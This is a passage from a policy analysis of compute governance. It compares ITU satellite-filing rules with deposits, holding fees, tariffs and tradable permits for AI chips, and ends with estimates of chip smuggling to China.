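A single deadline was even less useful for networks of thousands of satellites in lower orbits, because one launch could preserve the claim for the whole network. In 2019 ITU members therefore adopted milestones for certain frequency bands and services. Operators must launch 10% of the network within two years after the seven-year period ends, 50% within five years and all of it within seven, according to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*. The ITU also issues notices about approaching deadlines, such as *Application of Nos. 11.44/11.44.1 of the Radio Regulations* (2025), a December notice about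 networks whose seven years would run out in the second half of 2026.

### The Chinese filings of December 2025

In the last week of December 2025, China filed plans for about 203,000 satellites. CGTN (2026) reported that two networks of 96,714 satellites each made up most of the total, and that ITU records show the same Chinese research institute behind both. The institute had registered in China only on 30 December, according to Hill in *Weekly Wrap*.

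If the usual milestones apply to both networks, the timetable is roughly this:

| Years after filing | Date | Share in orbit | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | End of 2034 | 10% | 19,300 |
| 12 | End of 2037 | 50% | 96,700 |
| 14 | End of 2039 | 100% | 193,400 |

China had between 1,300 and 1,900 working satellites in June 2026, and its new commercial launch site on Hainan had two pads that could each support about 16 launches a year, according to SatNews. To meet even the first milestone from those two pads, China would have to launch about 67 satellites on every rocket for nine years. China has other launch sites and will presumably build more, so the plan is not impossible, but it is far beyond what the country can do now.

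Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, concludes from the filing's size that China does not intend to launch the satellites soon. Cheng and Ma (2026), in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*, point out that a filing gives no final right, because the networks must still pass technical review and meet the milestones. Both are correct, but a government can still hold a place in the queue for nine years before anyone counts its satellites, and those who file later must coordinate with it in the meantime.

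Fees would not have discouraged the filings. The ITU charges by "units", which measure the paperwork in a filing and depend on its frequencies, types of station and types of signal. For the most complex requests for coordination, the fees in Swiss francs are:

| Units in the filing | Received before 2026 | Received in 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 33,467 | 36,834 |
| 75,000 | 66,934 | 73,668 |
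| 475,000 | 66,934 | 110,501 |

The old fee stopped rising at 75,000 units. If each of the two large Chinese networks counted as one such request with a single configuration, the fee was at most 69 centimes per satellite. The new schedule has no ceiling and includes a temporary surcharge of 10.06%. It also counts more units for filings with many satellites or several layers of orbits. Governments can no longer use their one free filing a year on very large networks.

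China filed days before the new fees began, but the likely saving was tens of thousands of francs, which is trivial for a project of this size. The new fees are still meant only to cover costs. The expert group that drafted most of the changes wanted to charge more for large filings because they take more work, according to ITU's *Final Report of the Council Expert Group on Council Decision 482* (2025). The ITU had taken 5.8 to 13.6 months to process each of the ten largest networks it had received since 2020. A fee that covers this work can still be far too low to stop anyone from reserving orbits they don't need.

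### Why chips are different from orbital positions

Tonga could wait for a tenant because an empty orbital position doesn't wear out, but a chip loses value even in storage. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the same money buys 1.3 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. At that rate, matching the performance of a $25,000 chip costs about $19,200 a year later, so a company that stores 10,000 such chips loses roughly $58 million in the first year, even if it pays no fee. It might still store them if it expected a severe shortage or wanted to keep them from a rival.

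Chips, unlike orbital positions, can also be owned. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from owning a position in orbit, so the ITU can cancel an entry in its register without taking anyone's property. A chip's owner has paid for it, and in many countries a government that confiscated it would owe compensation.

The comparison with satellites is much closer for claims to chips that a company doesn't yet have, such as a share of an import quota, a permit to hold compute or a place in the queue for a grid connection. These claims cost little to keep and may become more valuable in a shortage, so rules against hoarding should focus on the unused ones. The rules should also set a shorter deadline than the ITU's nine years, which would span several generations of chips. Six to twelve months after the expected delivery would be more suitable.

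### A deposit that makes speculation a loss

Suppose a claim to a share of a chip quota costs 1,000 to file and has a 1% chance of being worth 1,000,000 to somebody else. The claim brings in 10,000 on average, so a speculator gains 9,000. Speculators would file many claims, and the office would soon have a long queue of companies with no plans to install chips.

The office could also require a deposit of 20,000, which it keeps if nobody installs anything by the deadline. If the speculator finds a buyer, the buyer installs the chips and the speculator gets the deposit back. In the other 99% of cases the speculator loses it, so the expected loss on the deposit is 19,800. The expected result is now 10,000 minus 1,000 minus 19,800, a loss of 10,800.

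A genuine user pays the same 1,000 and gets the 20,000 deposit back after installing the chips. If the money would otherwise have earned 10% a year, waiting a year costs the user 2,000. The user also loses the deposit if the project fails. For a start-up with a one in five chance of failure, that adds an expected loss of 4,000, so deposits are hardest on new companies with uncertain plans.

The deposit needed to deter speculation depends on the market. In this example, anything above about 9,100 would be enough. But if a shortage raised the chance of a resale above about 2.1%, speculation would be profitable again even with the 20,000 deposit. The office would have to raise deposits for new claims as the value of a claim rose.

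The case of Tonga's old satellite is a reason to refund deposits in proportion to the number of chips installed. If a single chip were enough to recover the whole deposit, speculators would install only one. Under a proportional rule, a company that claimed room for 1,000 chips and installed 600 would get back 12,000 of its deposit and keep a claim to 600. The office should also require evidence of installation, such as serial numbers and an inspection, because the ITU's experience shows that declarations of use are unreliable. It should extend the deadline when a company is waiting for an export licence or a grid connection, since neither delay is the company's fault.

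### Charging for what a holder reserves

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, said that a data centre that books 100 megawatts of electricity and uses 50 will still have to pay for the other 50, according to The Vanguard USA, citing Bernama. Fifty megawatts can power about 40,000 H100s, at about 1.2 megawatts per 1,000, so an unused reservation of that size can keep a large cluster off the grid.

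The charge is easy to administer because the electricity company already knows both numbers. It is less precise as a way to discourage leaving chips idle. An operator could waste power on pointless calculations to raise its consumption. The charge also penalises an operator that builds in stages, or whose chips are waiting for a US licence. Charging only for falling behind a schedule of planned consumption would be fairer to such operators.

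The United States recently made a similar change for satellites. The FCC used to start charging operators a yearly fee when a satellite was ready to operate. Under its rules for fiscal year 2025, the fee begins once the FCC has authorised the satellite, so holding an unused authorisation costs money each year (Lerman Senter, *FCC Adopts Regulatory Fees Order for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2025). The FCC also set separate rates for networks with fewer than 1,000 authorised satellites and for larger ones.

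A chip register could charge a company an annual fee from the date it receives a claim. Unlike a deposit, the fee adds up for as long as the company holds the claim, which gives it a reason to return the claim early. But the government keeps the money, so a genuine user whose construction is slow pays more than it would under a deposit.

### Fees that holders assess themselves

An official who sets a holding fee has to guess what a claim is worth. In *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed having the holder declare the value instead. The holder pays a percentage of that value each year and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price.

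Suppose a permit for 1,000 H100s is worth $20 million to its holder and the annual fee is 5% of the declared value. Declaring the full value costs $1 million a year. If the holder declares only $10 million, it saves $500,000, but a rival can take the permit for $10 million less than it is worth to the holder. Understating saves money on average only if the chance of a rival taking the permit within the year is below 5%. A hoarder with no use for the permit must either declare a high value and pay the fee on it every year, or declare a low one and probably lose the permit to someone who will use it.

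Paul Milgrom, Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang adapted the idea to radio spectrum as a "depreciating licence". Each year the holder names a price for the licence, loses a fixed share of it, say 5%, and has to buy that share back at the named price. Anyone else can buy the whole licence at the same price. This works much like an annual fee, without a separate tax.

The main objection is that owners will invest less if they can lose a permit at any time. A data centre's buildings, cooling and network are worth much less without permission to run the chips. The fee also rises with the permit's value. An improvement that costs $1 million and adds $1.04 million to that value would normally be worth making, but a 5% fee on the added value is $52,000 a year, which exceeds the $40,000 gain in the first year. A lower rate would discourage investment less but make it safer to understate the value. The economists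 accept this trade-off and favour a moderate rate.

For AI chips, forced sales would create other problems. A wealthy AI company could buy out a university, or a front company could buy permits for a foreign government. The office would have to check buyers before each sale, which would bring back much of the delay of licensing. A self-assessed fee suits unused permits, whose holders have built nothing yet, better than the permits of a running cluster.

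### The US chip tariff of January 2026

The 25% charge that President Trump attached to H200 sales is formally a tariff on imports, and comes to $6,250 on a chip worth $25,000. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 15 January. The tariff does not apply to imports for US data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and several other American uses. Importers get no refund if they re-export the chips, so a chip from Taiwan that passes through the United States on its way to China is taxed in full.

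According to Mondaq (2026), the tariff covers only chips within two narrow bands of TPP and memory speed, which match the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Mondaq describes it as carrying out Trump's earlier announcement that the United States would receive 25% of the value of H200 sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the charge is an import tariff.

One of the exemptions favours large American holders. It covers a data centre only if the site has more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, enough for roughly 80,000 H100s. A smaller company has to qualify under another exemption, such as those for start-ups or research.

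The tariff does nothing to discourage hoarding, because the importer pays the same whether the chips run all day or stay in a warehouse. Its revenue from China depends on sales that Nvidia had stopped making by November 2026. The tariff may do more to change where companies send their chips for testing and assembly. Any such tax also widens the gap between legal and smuggled prices, which gives smugglers a larger margin.

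### Does a higher price make AI safer?

Some supporters of charges on compute hope that slower, more expensive development will be safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) tests this idea with an economic model in which companies compete to develop a dangerous technology. Each company divides its spending between performance, which helps it beat its rivals, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Safety may cost more as performance rises.

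In the model, if companies are identical, a higher price of compute increases safety if and only if performance grows faster than safety when a company spends more on both. Suppose compute becomes cheaper and every company doubles its spending on performance and on safety. If performance triples while the output of safety work only doubles, cheaper compute has made a disaster more likely, so a fee would help. If the output of safety work triples while performance only doubles, a fee would make a disaster more likely. Nobody has measured which case applies to advanced AI, so the model can't be used to decide whether a general fee is a good idea.

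Charges or subsidies that treat companies differently have less obvious effects. A large enough subsidy to one company can make the risk of disaster as small as desired, because a company far ahead of its rivals can afford to spend on safety. A modest subsidy can increase the risk if it brings a weaker company closer to the leader, or if rivals take more risks to catch up. Even subsidising the more safety-conscious company often reduces safety, unless it is much more cautious than the others.

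By the same reasoning, a fee that only the largest company paid might make the race closer and more dangerous. Exempting small laboratories that are not in the race should do little harm, but charging the second-largest developer a lower rate could be harmful.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien, one of the model's creators, thinks that simply changing the price is an unpromising way to improve safety. He expects better results from charges that depend on what a company does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit. If the holding fee were $50 per chip, a 50% discount would save a company with 100,000 chips $2.5 million a year. That is 0.1% of what the chips cost at $25,000 each, so the discount would have to be much larger to influence a leading developer.

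## Permits that can be bought and sold

A cap-and-trade system fixes the total amount of compute companies can hold and lets them settle the price by trading permits, whereas an annual fee sets the price and lets them decide how much to hold. A company that wants more than its share has to buy permits from one that can manage with less. The European Union has run a system like this for carbon emissions since 2005. No government has tried one for compute, so the case for it rests on carbon markets, economic models and a few proposals from 2026.

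### What the cap covers

A government could cap the number of chips companies hold, the number factories build, or the amount of computation chips perform. A cap on holdings fits a chip register best. On a fixed date each year, every company would need one permit for each H100-equivalent on its account. Companies would need permits for idle chips too, which would give them a reason to sell those chips.

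A cap on building requires a permit only once, when a factory makes the chip. This type of cap is the easiest to enforce because fewer than twenty factories make the chips that matter. But the roughly 20 million chips already in use would need no permits, so companies that bought early would keep their advantage. The total number of chips in use would also rise in any year when factories built more chips than owners scrapped.

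A cap on calculations comes closest to what governments care about, since calculating is what trains models and uses most of the electricity. At 40% of its rated 8-bit speed, one H100 performs about 2.5×10^22 operations a year, so a company running 100,000 of them would need permits for 2.5×10^27 operations a year. A chip register can't show how many operations were performed, so the regulator would need usage logs from every data centre. Even then, a chip may have spent a logged hour calculating or waiting for data.

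### Issuing, saving and surrendering permits

The government can auction the permits or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe two common ways of giving them away. Under grandfathering, each company gets a fixed fraction of what it used in the past. If the fraction is 0.9, a company that used 1,000 units gets 900 permits, and a company founded last month gets none. Under benchmarking, the regulator multiplies a company's output by a standard allowance per unit of output, so efficient companies get more than they need. Carbon markets in the EU, China, California and South Korea all give away at least some of their permits, because companies might otherwise move somewhere with looser rules.

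Another drawback of grandfathering is that any company that expects it has a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the rules begin.

Carbon markets usually let companies save unused permits for later years. This does little harm to the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whenever a company emits it. A saved compute permit, by contrast, becomes more powerful. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as the 2025 draft treaty assumes, a permit saved for two years can train a model that would have needed nine permits when the government issued it. A compute regulator should probably let permits expire, or make saved ones cover less compute each year.

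At the end of the year, each company surrenders enough permits to cover its compute, and the regulator cancels them. Auditors then check some of the companies. If a permit costs 30 and auditors catch one cheat in ten, getting caught has to cost more than 300 per missing permit, or companies will save money on average by cheating. The EU's carbon market fines companies €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of emissions not covered by a permit, and the companies still have to surrender the missing permits the following year.

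### A trade between two firms

Suppose two firms each receive 50 permits, and one unit of compute requires one permit. Firm A values its next unit at 100 minus the number it already uses, and firm B values its next unit at 60 minus the number it already uses. When both use 50 units, A would pay up to 50 for another permit, and B would sell one for any price above 10.

They keep trading until both put the same value on the next unit. This happens when A uses 70 and B uses 30, at a price of 30 per permit:

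| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Permits received | 50 | 50 |
| Units used after trading | 70 | 30 |
| Value of the 20 units traded | 800 gained | 400 lost |
| Payment | Pays 600 | Receives 600 |
| Gain from trading | 200 | 200 |

The trade creates a gain of 400 without changing the total amount of compute. Both firms would have missed this gain under a fixed quota of 50 each.

If the government auctioned the 100 permits instead, A would still end up with 70 and B with 30, at the same price of 30 per permit, but the firms would pay the government a total of 3,000. The initial allocation therefore determines who gets the money but has little effect on who does the computing, as long as both firms can afford to buy permits and neither can manipulate the price.

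### Requiring more permits from riskier firms

In this simple market, a unit of compute requires the same number of permits however dangerous its use. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article by Christoph for the World Economic Forum, proposes a market that takes risk into account. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute for those runs over a given period. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Christoph hopes companies would then improve safety to lower their costs, rather than treat it as a public-relations claim.

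Suppose evaluators judge A riskier and require it to surrender 1.5 permits per unit. A now buys compute only until its next unit is worth 1.5 times the permit price, while B buys until its next unit is worth the price itself. The permits for both firms still have to add up to 100. The price that satisfies all three conditions is about 34. The table compares this with two other ways of setting the weights:

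| Rule | Permits issued | Price | A's units | B's units | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permit per unit for both | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 1.5 per unit for A | 100 | 33.8 | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |
| 1.5 per unit for A, extra permits issued | 132 | 24 | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| 0.5 per unit for B | 100 | 24 | 76 | 48 | 124 |

Total compute falls in the second row because A's 49 units take up 74 of the 100 permits, leaving only 26 for B. A computes less than before but needs 74 permits instead of 70, which raises the price B pays, so B has to cut back too, even though it is the safer firm. To move compute from A to B without changing the total, the regulator has to issue 132 permits.

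A discount for the safer firm has the opposite effect. If B needs only half a permit per unit of compute, it leaves more permits for A, the riskier firm, whose use rises from 70 to 76. To hold total compute at 100, the regulator would have to issue only 80 permits. A risk-weighted cap limits permits rather than compute, so the regulator would have to recalculate the number of permits every time a developer's multiplier changed.

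The evaluators would also come under great pressure. Reducing A's multiplier from 1.5 to 1 would be worth about 1,050 to A, five times what it gained from trading. A would therefore have a strong incentive to improve safety, as Christoph intends, and an equally strong one to pressure the evaluators. B would want the evaluators to be harsh on A, because B earns about 80 more when A has the higher multiplier.

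Christoph compares the system to banking rules, under which banks need more capital to back riskier assets. But regulators let many large banks calculate their own risk weights, and the results often understated the risk. Evaluators of AI developers would face a further difficulty because they would have to set the multiplier before the model was trained. They could judge only the developer's safeguards and its earlier models.

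### Bornstein and Bedi's market for running models

Bornstein and Bedi have a different aim. They want to reduce emissions from AI and help academics and small companies, which can't afford as much compute as the leading developers. Their system would give each large AI company free allowances of electric power according to this formula:

A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured in calculations. B is the benchmark, the power a calculation should need. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can raise for companies that use clean energy or lower for those that broke the rules the year before. F is the number of calculations the company's allowances cover, which equals the allowances, A, divided by E, the power the company actually needs per calculation.

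For example, suppose two companies each perform 1,000 units of calculation, the benchmark is one allowance per unit and C is 1. Both receive 1,000 allowances. The more efficient company needs 0.8 allowances per unit, so it uses 800 and can sell 200. The other is wasteful and needs 1.25 per unit, or 1,250 in total, so it has to buy 250.

Bornstein and Bedi also use a simple model to show that companies would compute less under their system. A company that performs x calculations loses x^(−k) from its AI model's errors, where k measures how quickly more compute reduces them. Each calculation also costs an amount a. Without permits, the company's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With permits, each calculation also uses up a right that the company could have sold for a price b, so the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

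With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 5. If its allowances cover 10 units, it sells the allowances for the other 5 and ends up better off than with no system. It gains as long as its allowances cover more than about 6.7 units.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed permit price. If every company were like this one and had allowances for 10 units, all of them would want to sell 5 and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and they would all go back to using 10. The reduction in the model comes from the assumed price, and F affects only how many permits the company buys or sells. The model also covers a single year, so companies can't save permits.

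The allocation formula causes a more serious problem, because O has no ceiling. If every company doubles its calculations, the regulator has to issue twice as many allowances. The system therefore limits the average power used per calculation but not total power. It may even encourage efficient companies to compute more. Suppose a company's allowances always cover 1.25 times its current use. Each extra calculation then gives it a spare quarter of a permit to sell. With the numbers above, its best choice is 20 units, twice as many as with no system. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of basing output on a two-year average, which would weaken this incentive without removing it. The regulator could solve the problem by scaling down everyone's allowances to fit a fixed total.

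Their cap applies only to inference, which means running finished models for customers. They fear that a cap on all compute would be too harsh and damage research. They also point out that inference brings in most of the revenue of companies such as OpenAI and causes a large share of AI's emissions. The choice makes sense for an environmental policy, but it leaves out training and the models a developer runs for its own research, which matter to a government worried about dangerous models. The boundary between training and inference would also be hard to enforce. Developers now train models partly by having them answer huge numbers of questions and rewarding the good answers, and the chips do much the same work when a model answers customers.

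### Plan A's permits to build

Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement, would apply permits earlier, before anyone builds the hardware. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, presents the plan as a scenario in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

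In one scenario, countries confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones and cap how many robots and how much compute they produce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the scenario's rule for dividing this capacity among companies. Governments sell permits to build robots or compute "to the highest bidder", and companies can then trade the permits freely.

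The Plan A scenario allows production to grow fourfold a year, but Rodriguez and Cox describe the cap as one doubling a year. The confusion may come from the scenario's economy, which roughly doubles every year. After three years, the fourfold limit would allow 64 times the original production, while a doubling limit would allow eight times.

The scenario's cap is very loose by today's standards. In 2032 it allows the United States 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The chip limit is 250 times the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, even if each of those counts as an H100. The cap still restricts companies in the scenario because AI has made them so productive that they want far more robots and chips, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

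A cap that grows this fast lets an enormous stock of compute build up. Kokotajlo acknowledges in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if the deal collapsed, countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. To avoid this, Plan A calls for countries to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it collapses. Companies would presumably bid less for permits if they thought their hardware might be destroyed.

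One commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post prefers a variant that tightly restricts the supply of compute and lets algorithm research continue, but more slowly because chips are scarce. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This variant would need a much lower cap than Plan A's, and would leave less to destroy if the deal failed.

The two governments would also have to agree on each country's share. Dividing permits by population would give China about four times as many as the United States. Dividing them by current holdings would give China very few, because its known stock of AI chips is small. An auction among companies wouldn't determine the shares, because each government would auction only its own country's permits.

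Astral Codex Ten explains that if Plan A ever extended its cap to consumer hardware, manufacturers could still make unlimited numbers of chips redesigned to be useless for training AI. This is a crude form of risk weighting, with a multiplier of zero for the safe design. It may work better than weighting developers, because an engineer can test a chip design once and apply the result to millions of chips.

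### Who gains from the revenue

Plan A would pay the permit revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". If the US government sold 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. Compute permits would add to this. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–2037, so most families would depend on such payments.

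Growiec and colleagues treat this arrangement as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. They argue that once AI can do every important job, software will be plentiful and hardware will limit the economy. Most income will then go to whoever owns the chips and robots. Permit revenue would keep pace with that income, whereas a tax on the output of AI models would bring in a shrinking share of total income.

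The dividend would make incomes more equal but leave ownership as it is. A few companies would still hold the chips and robots, and everyone else would depend on the payments continuing. Growiec and colleagues favour giving each citizen a share of the capital itself, which people could not sell, because this also spreads ownership. They also think permits would give companies less opportunity than an ordinary capital tax to hide assets or move them abroad, because the government collects the money before a company builds anything.

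Their model shows the direction of change but not its size, and it assumes that people stay in control of AI. The argument holds only for auctioned permits. Under Bornstein and Bedi's free allocation, the companies would keep the permits' full value and the public would receive none of it.

A dividend may make permits popular, but it could also affect how governments set the cap, because it gives the public a reason to want more permits issued. In the two-firm example, auctioning 40 permits raises 2,400, while auctioning 80 raises 3,200, the most possible. If safety required a cap of 40, voters would receive a quarter less than at a cap of 80.

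Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors, evaluation centres and other public goods for safety in countries that lack them. This would give those countries a reason to support the system. But the largest auctions would take place where the largest developers are, so the plan depends on rich governments giving much of the money away.

### The European carbon market

As Christoph recounts, EU regulators issued too many permits at first and prices crashed. Companies could not save permits from the first phase for use after 2007, so surplus permits were almost worthless by the end of that year. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the market have fallen by about 47%.

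The 47% fall in emissions is encouraging, but the market caused only part of it. Europe also went through a deep recession, subsidised wind and solar power, and burned less coal. Still, the fall shows that a permit market that fails early can recover. Christoph draws a similar lesson from it, arguing that imperfect pricing is better than none.

The recovery was slow, however, and permit prices stayed below €10 for most of the period from 2012 to 2017, by which time the market had been open for more than a decade. Christoph thinks governments have only two or three years to set rules for AI compute before power becomes too concentrated. If a compute market took as long to repair as the carbon market did, the repairs would come too late by his timetable.

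Over-allocation would also work differently for compute, because demand grows so much faster. Without a cap, the two firms in the example would use 160 units, so if the regulator issued 170 permits, the price would be zero and the cap would not limit use. If demand grew by half the following year, so that A valued its next unit at 150 minus its use and B at 90 minus its use, the price of the same 170 permits would rise from zero to 35. Companies could protect themselves against such increases with futures contracts on compute, but the regulator would still face pressure to issue more permits.

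Many economists recommend dealing with such jumps through a price ceiling, under which the regulator sells extra permits whenever the price reaches a set level. This works well for carbon, because emitting slightly more in one year does little additional damage. But selling extra permits would defeat the purpose of a compute cap meant to prevent a particular dangerous level of capability.

### Buying permits to keep rivals out

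The EU carbon market covers around 10,000 power stations, factories and other sites, while a market for large amounts of compute would have a handful of big buyers, some of which compete directly with the companies they would buy from. A rich developer might buy permits it hardly needs, just to stop a rival from growing.

In the two-firm example, B's last 30 units are worth 1,350 to B but only 450 to A, so A would normally not buy them. But if driving B out of business would bring A more than 900 in extra profit, A could offer B a price that leaves both firms better off. Both would then agree to the trade, and customers would be left with a monopoly.

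Bornstein and Bedi reply that the regulator can reduce a company's assistance factor, and so its free allowances, if the company takes "monopolistic actions". They also expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling spare allowances to wasteful rivals, which would help them survive their early years.

The penalty is probably too weak. If A lost a fifth of its 50 free permits, it would pay 300 to replace them at the normal price, which is less than a monopoly might be worth. If the government auctioned all the permits, A would have no free permits to lose. The income from spare allowances is a better argument, but it depends on small companies being more efficient. A start-up that rents old chips may use more power per calculation than Google does, and it would then have to pay Google for allowances.

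Limits on holdings address hoarding more directly. California's carbon market limits how many permits one company can hold and how many it can buy at a single auction. A regulator of compute permits could set similar limits, along with a deadline for using each permit. It would have to count permits held by a company's subsidiaries and close partners toward the company's limit, since a developer could otherwise have its cloud supplier hold permits on its behalf.

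### Why a unit of compute is unlike a tonne of carbon

Trading carbon permits doesn't affect the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. But the effect of a unit of compute depends on its use, which could be forecasting the weather or helping to design a weapon. Christoph accepts that compute is not itself a harm, and wants permits to be only one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

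This is a good defence of permits as part of a larger system, but it doesn't support his broader claim that imperfect pricing is better than no pricing. The economic model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager gives the same reason to doubt permits as it does to doubt fees, because both make compute more expensive for safety work too.

Better algorithms weaken the comparison further. If production grows fourfold in a year, as Plan A allows, and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third, that year's production can support twelve times as much capability as the previous year's. A cap may speed up the fall in compute needed by making efficiency more valuable. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which they believe found more efficient methods partly because US export controls limited its access to chips. This effect serves their purposes, but it could work against a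 government that wants to restrict what models can do.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post raises the same worry about Plan A. Researchers could publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make restrictions on giant data centres useless. Another reader replies that the plan also includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The commenter is not satisfied, because Plan A would require companies to publish their research, and published ideas spread quickly. A permit market can't resolve this disagreement because it provides no way to count ideas.

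### Splitting work to avoid permits

Christoph's cap covers only high-stakes training runs, so developers have a reason to make their runs look smaller. Suppose permits are required above 10^26 FLOP and a developer wants to use 3×10^26. It could avoid needing a permit for any single stage by training in four stages of 7.5×10^25 FLOP, each starting from the model the previous stage produced.

Christoph lists this among the serious design problems, but says that financial regulators deal with similar tricks. One remedy is to count all the compute that went into a model, including its earlier versions. The regulator would need records of where each model came from, and a developer could falsify these more easily than the number of chips in a building. Closer monitoring would also increase another risk he mentions, that governments use it to spy on private research.

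Plan A largely avoids the problem by attaching the permit to the hardware. A company that splits a training run into four parts still needs the same chips, and has already paid for permits to build them. The disadvantage is that a hospital pays as much per chip as a developer of dangerous models. Permits on training runs can distinguish better between uses. A government could combine the two by requiring permits for all large holdings of chips and extra permits for the riskiest runs.

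### When to restrict trading

The gain of 400 in the two-firm example includes only the value of compute to the firms. Suppose each unit does 25 more harm to the public when A uses it than when B does. Moving 20 units from B to A then causes 500 more harm, so the trade makes society worse off by 100.

A ban on trading would prevent this loss, but it would also prevent useful trades. The first unit traded is worth about 40 more to A than to B, which exceeds the harm of 25. The best outcome is for A to buy 7.5 units, which leaves a net gain of about 56. The regulator could achieve this by charging 25 for each permit that A buys from B. It should ban the trade completely only if the additional harm is 40 or more per unit, so a regulator that knew these numbers would rarely need a ban.

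No regulator knows them, and the harm may not rise steadily with each purchase. If the main danger is that one developer gathers enough compute for a particular kind of training run, its first few purchases may be harmless and the last one disastrous. A limit on holdings suits this case better than a charge. If no firm may hold more than 60 permits, A can buy ten from B, and the two firms still get 300 of the 400 they would gain from unrestricted trading.

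Who buys permits matters as much as how many they buy. The model by Jensen and colleagues implies that a purchase that helps the second-placed company catch up may be more dangerous than one that extends the leader's advantage, whereas competition regulators would usually prefer the purchase that helps the second-placed company. A sale to a foreign company could have the same effect as exporting chips. Governments would therefore probably insist on approving the buyers of large blocks of permits, and allow free trading only in smaller amounts among companies they had already checked.

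## Chips sold outside the register

A company that can't get a licence, a share of the quota or a permit may be willing to pay more than the official price for chips. Anyone who can buy in the official market then has a chance to resell at a profit. Black markets in rationed petrol arise for the same reason. Most of the evidence on off-register chip sales comes from smuggling to China in breach of US export controls. Sales within one country would probably be easier to hide, because the chips wouldn't have to cross a border.

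### When an off-register sale pays

An off-register sale is profitable on average if:

price gap > handling cost + (chance of detection × loss if caught)

The price gap is what the excluded buyer pays minus the chip's official price. Handling includes transport and middlemen's fees. The loss includes fines, confiscated chips and time in prison.

Suppose a chip's official price is $25,000 and an excluded buyer offers $40,000, which is $15,000 more. If handling costs nothing and the authorities catch 5% of sales, selling to that buyer is unprofitable on average only if getting caught costs the seller more than $300,000 per chip (15,000 divided by 0.05), or twelve times the official price. If handling costs $5,000, the threshold falls to $200,000.

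Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for two smuggled orders. One order of about 2,000 chips rose from $50 million to $103 million, or $26,500 per chip. Another, of 4,800 chips, rose from $180 million to $230 million, or $10,400 per chip. Ignoring handling costs, it would take these losses per chip to deter such sales:

| Price gap per chip | 5% chance of detection | 10% | 25% |
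|---|---|---|---|
| $10,400 | $208,000 | $104,000 | $41,600 |
| $15,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| $26,500 | $530,000 | $265,000 | $106,000 |

US fines are much lower than the figures in the 5% column. The maximum fine, which Applied Materials paid, is twice the value of the goods, or $50,000 for a $25,000 chip. If the seller also loses the chip, the total loss of $75,000 deters a sale with a $15,000 gap only when the chance of detection is above 20%.

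Prison adds to the loss, but sentences don't grow in proportion to the number of chips. If a smuggler would pay $1 million to avoid a year in prison, that year adds $100,000 per chip to the loss for a sale of ten chips, but only $500 per chip for a sale of 2,000. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026).

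### How many chips reach China

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. On one route, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on. On the other, real cloud companies buy in bulk and pass on part of what they receive. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, whose advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s. They consider the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable.

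Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is much higher than the CNAS figure, mainly because it covers a second year, in which smugglers moved more chips, and faster ones. Its estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling to get 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000. The two estimates are not fully independent because they rely on some of the same press reports.

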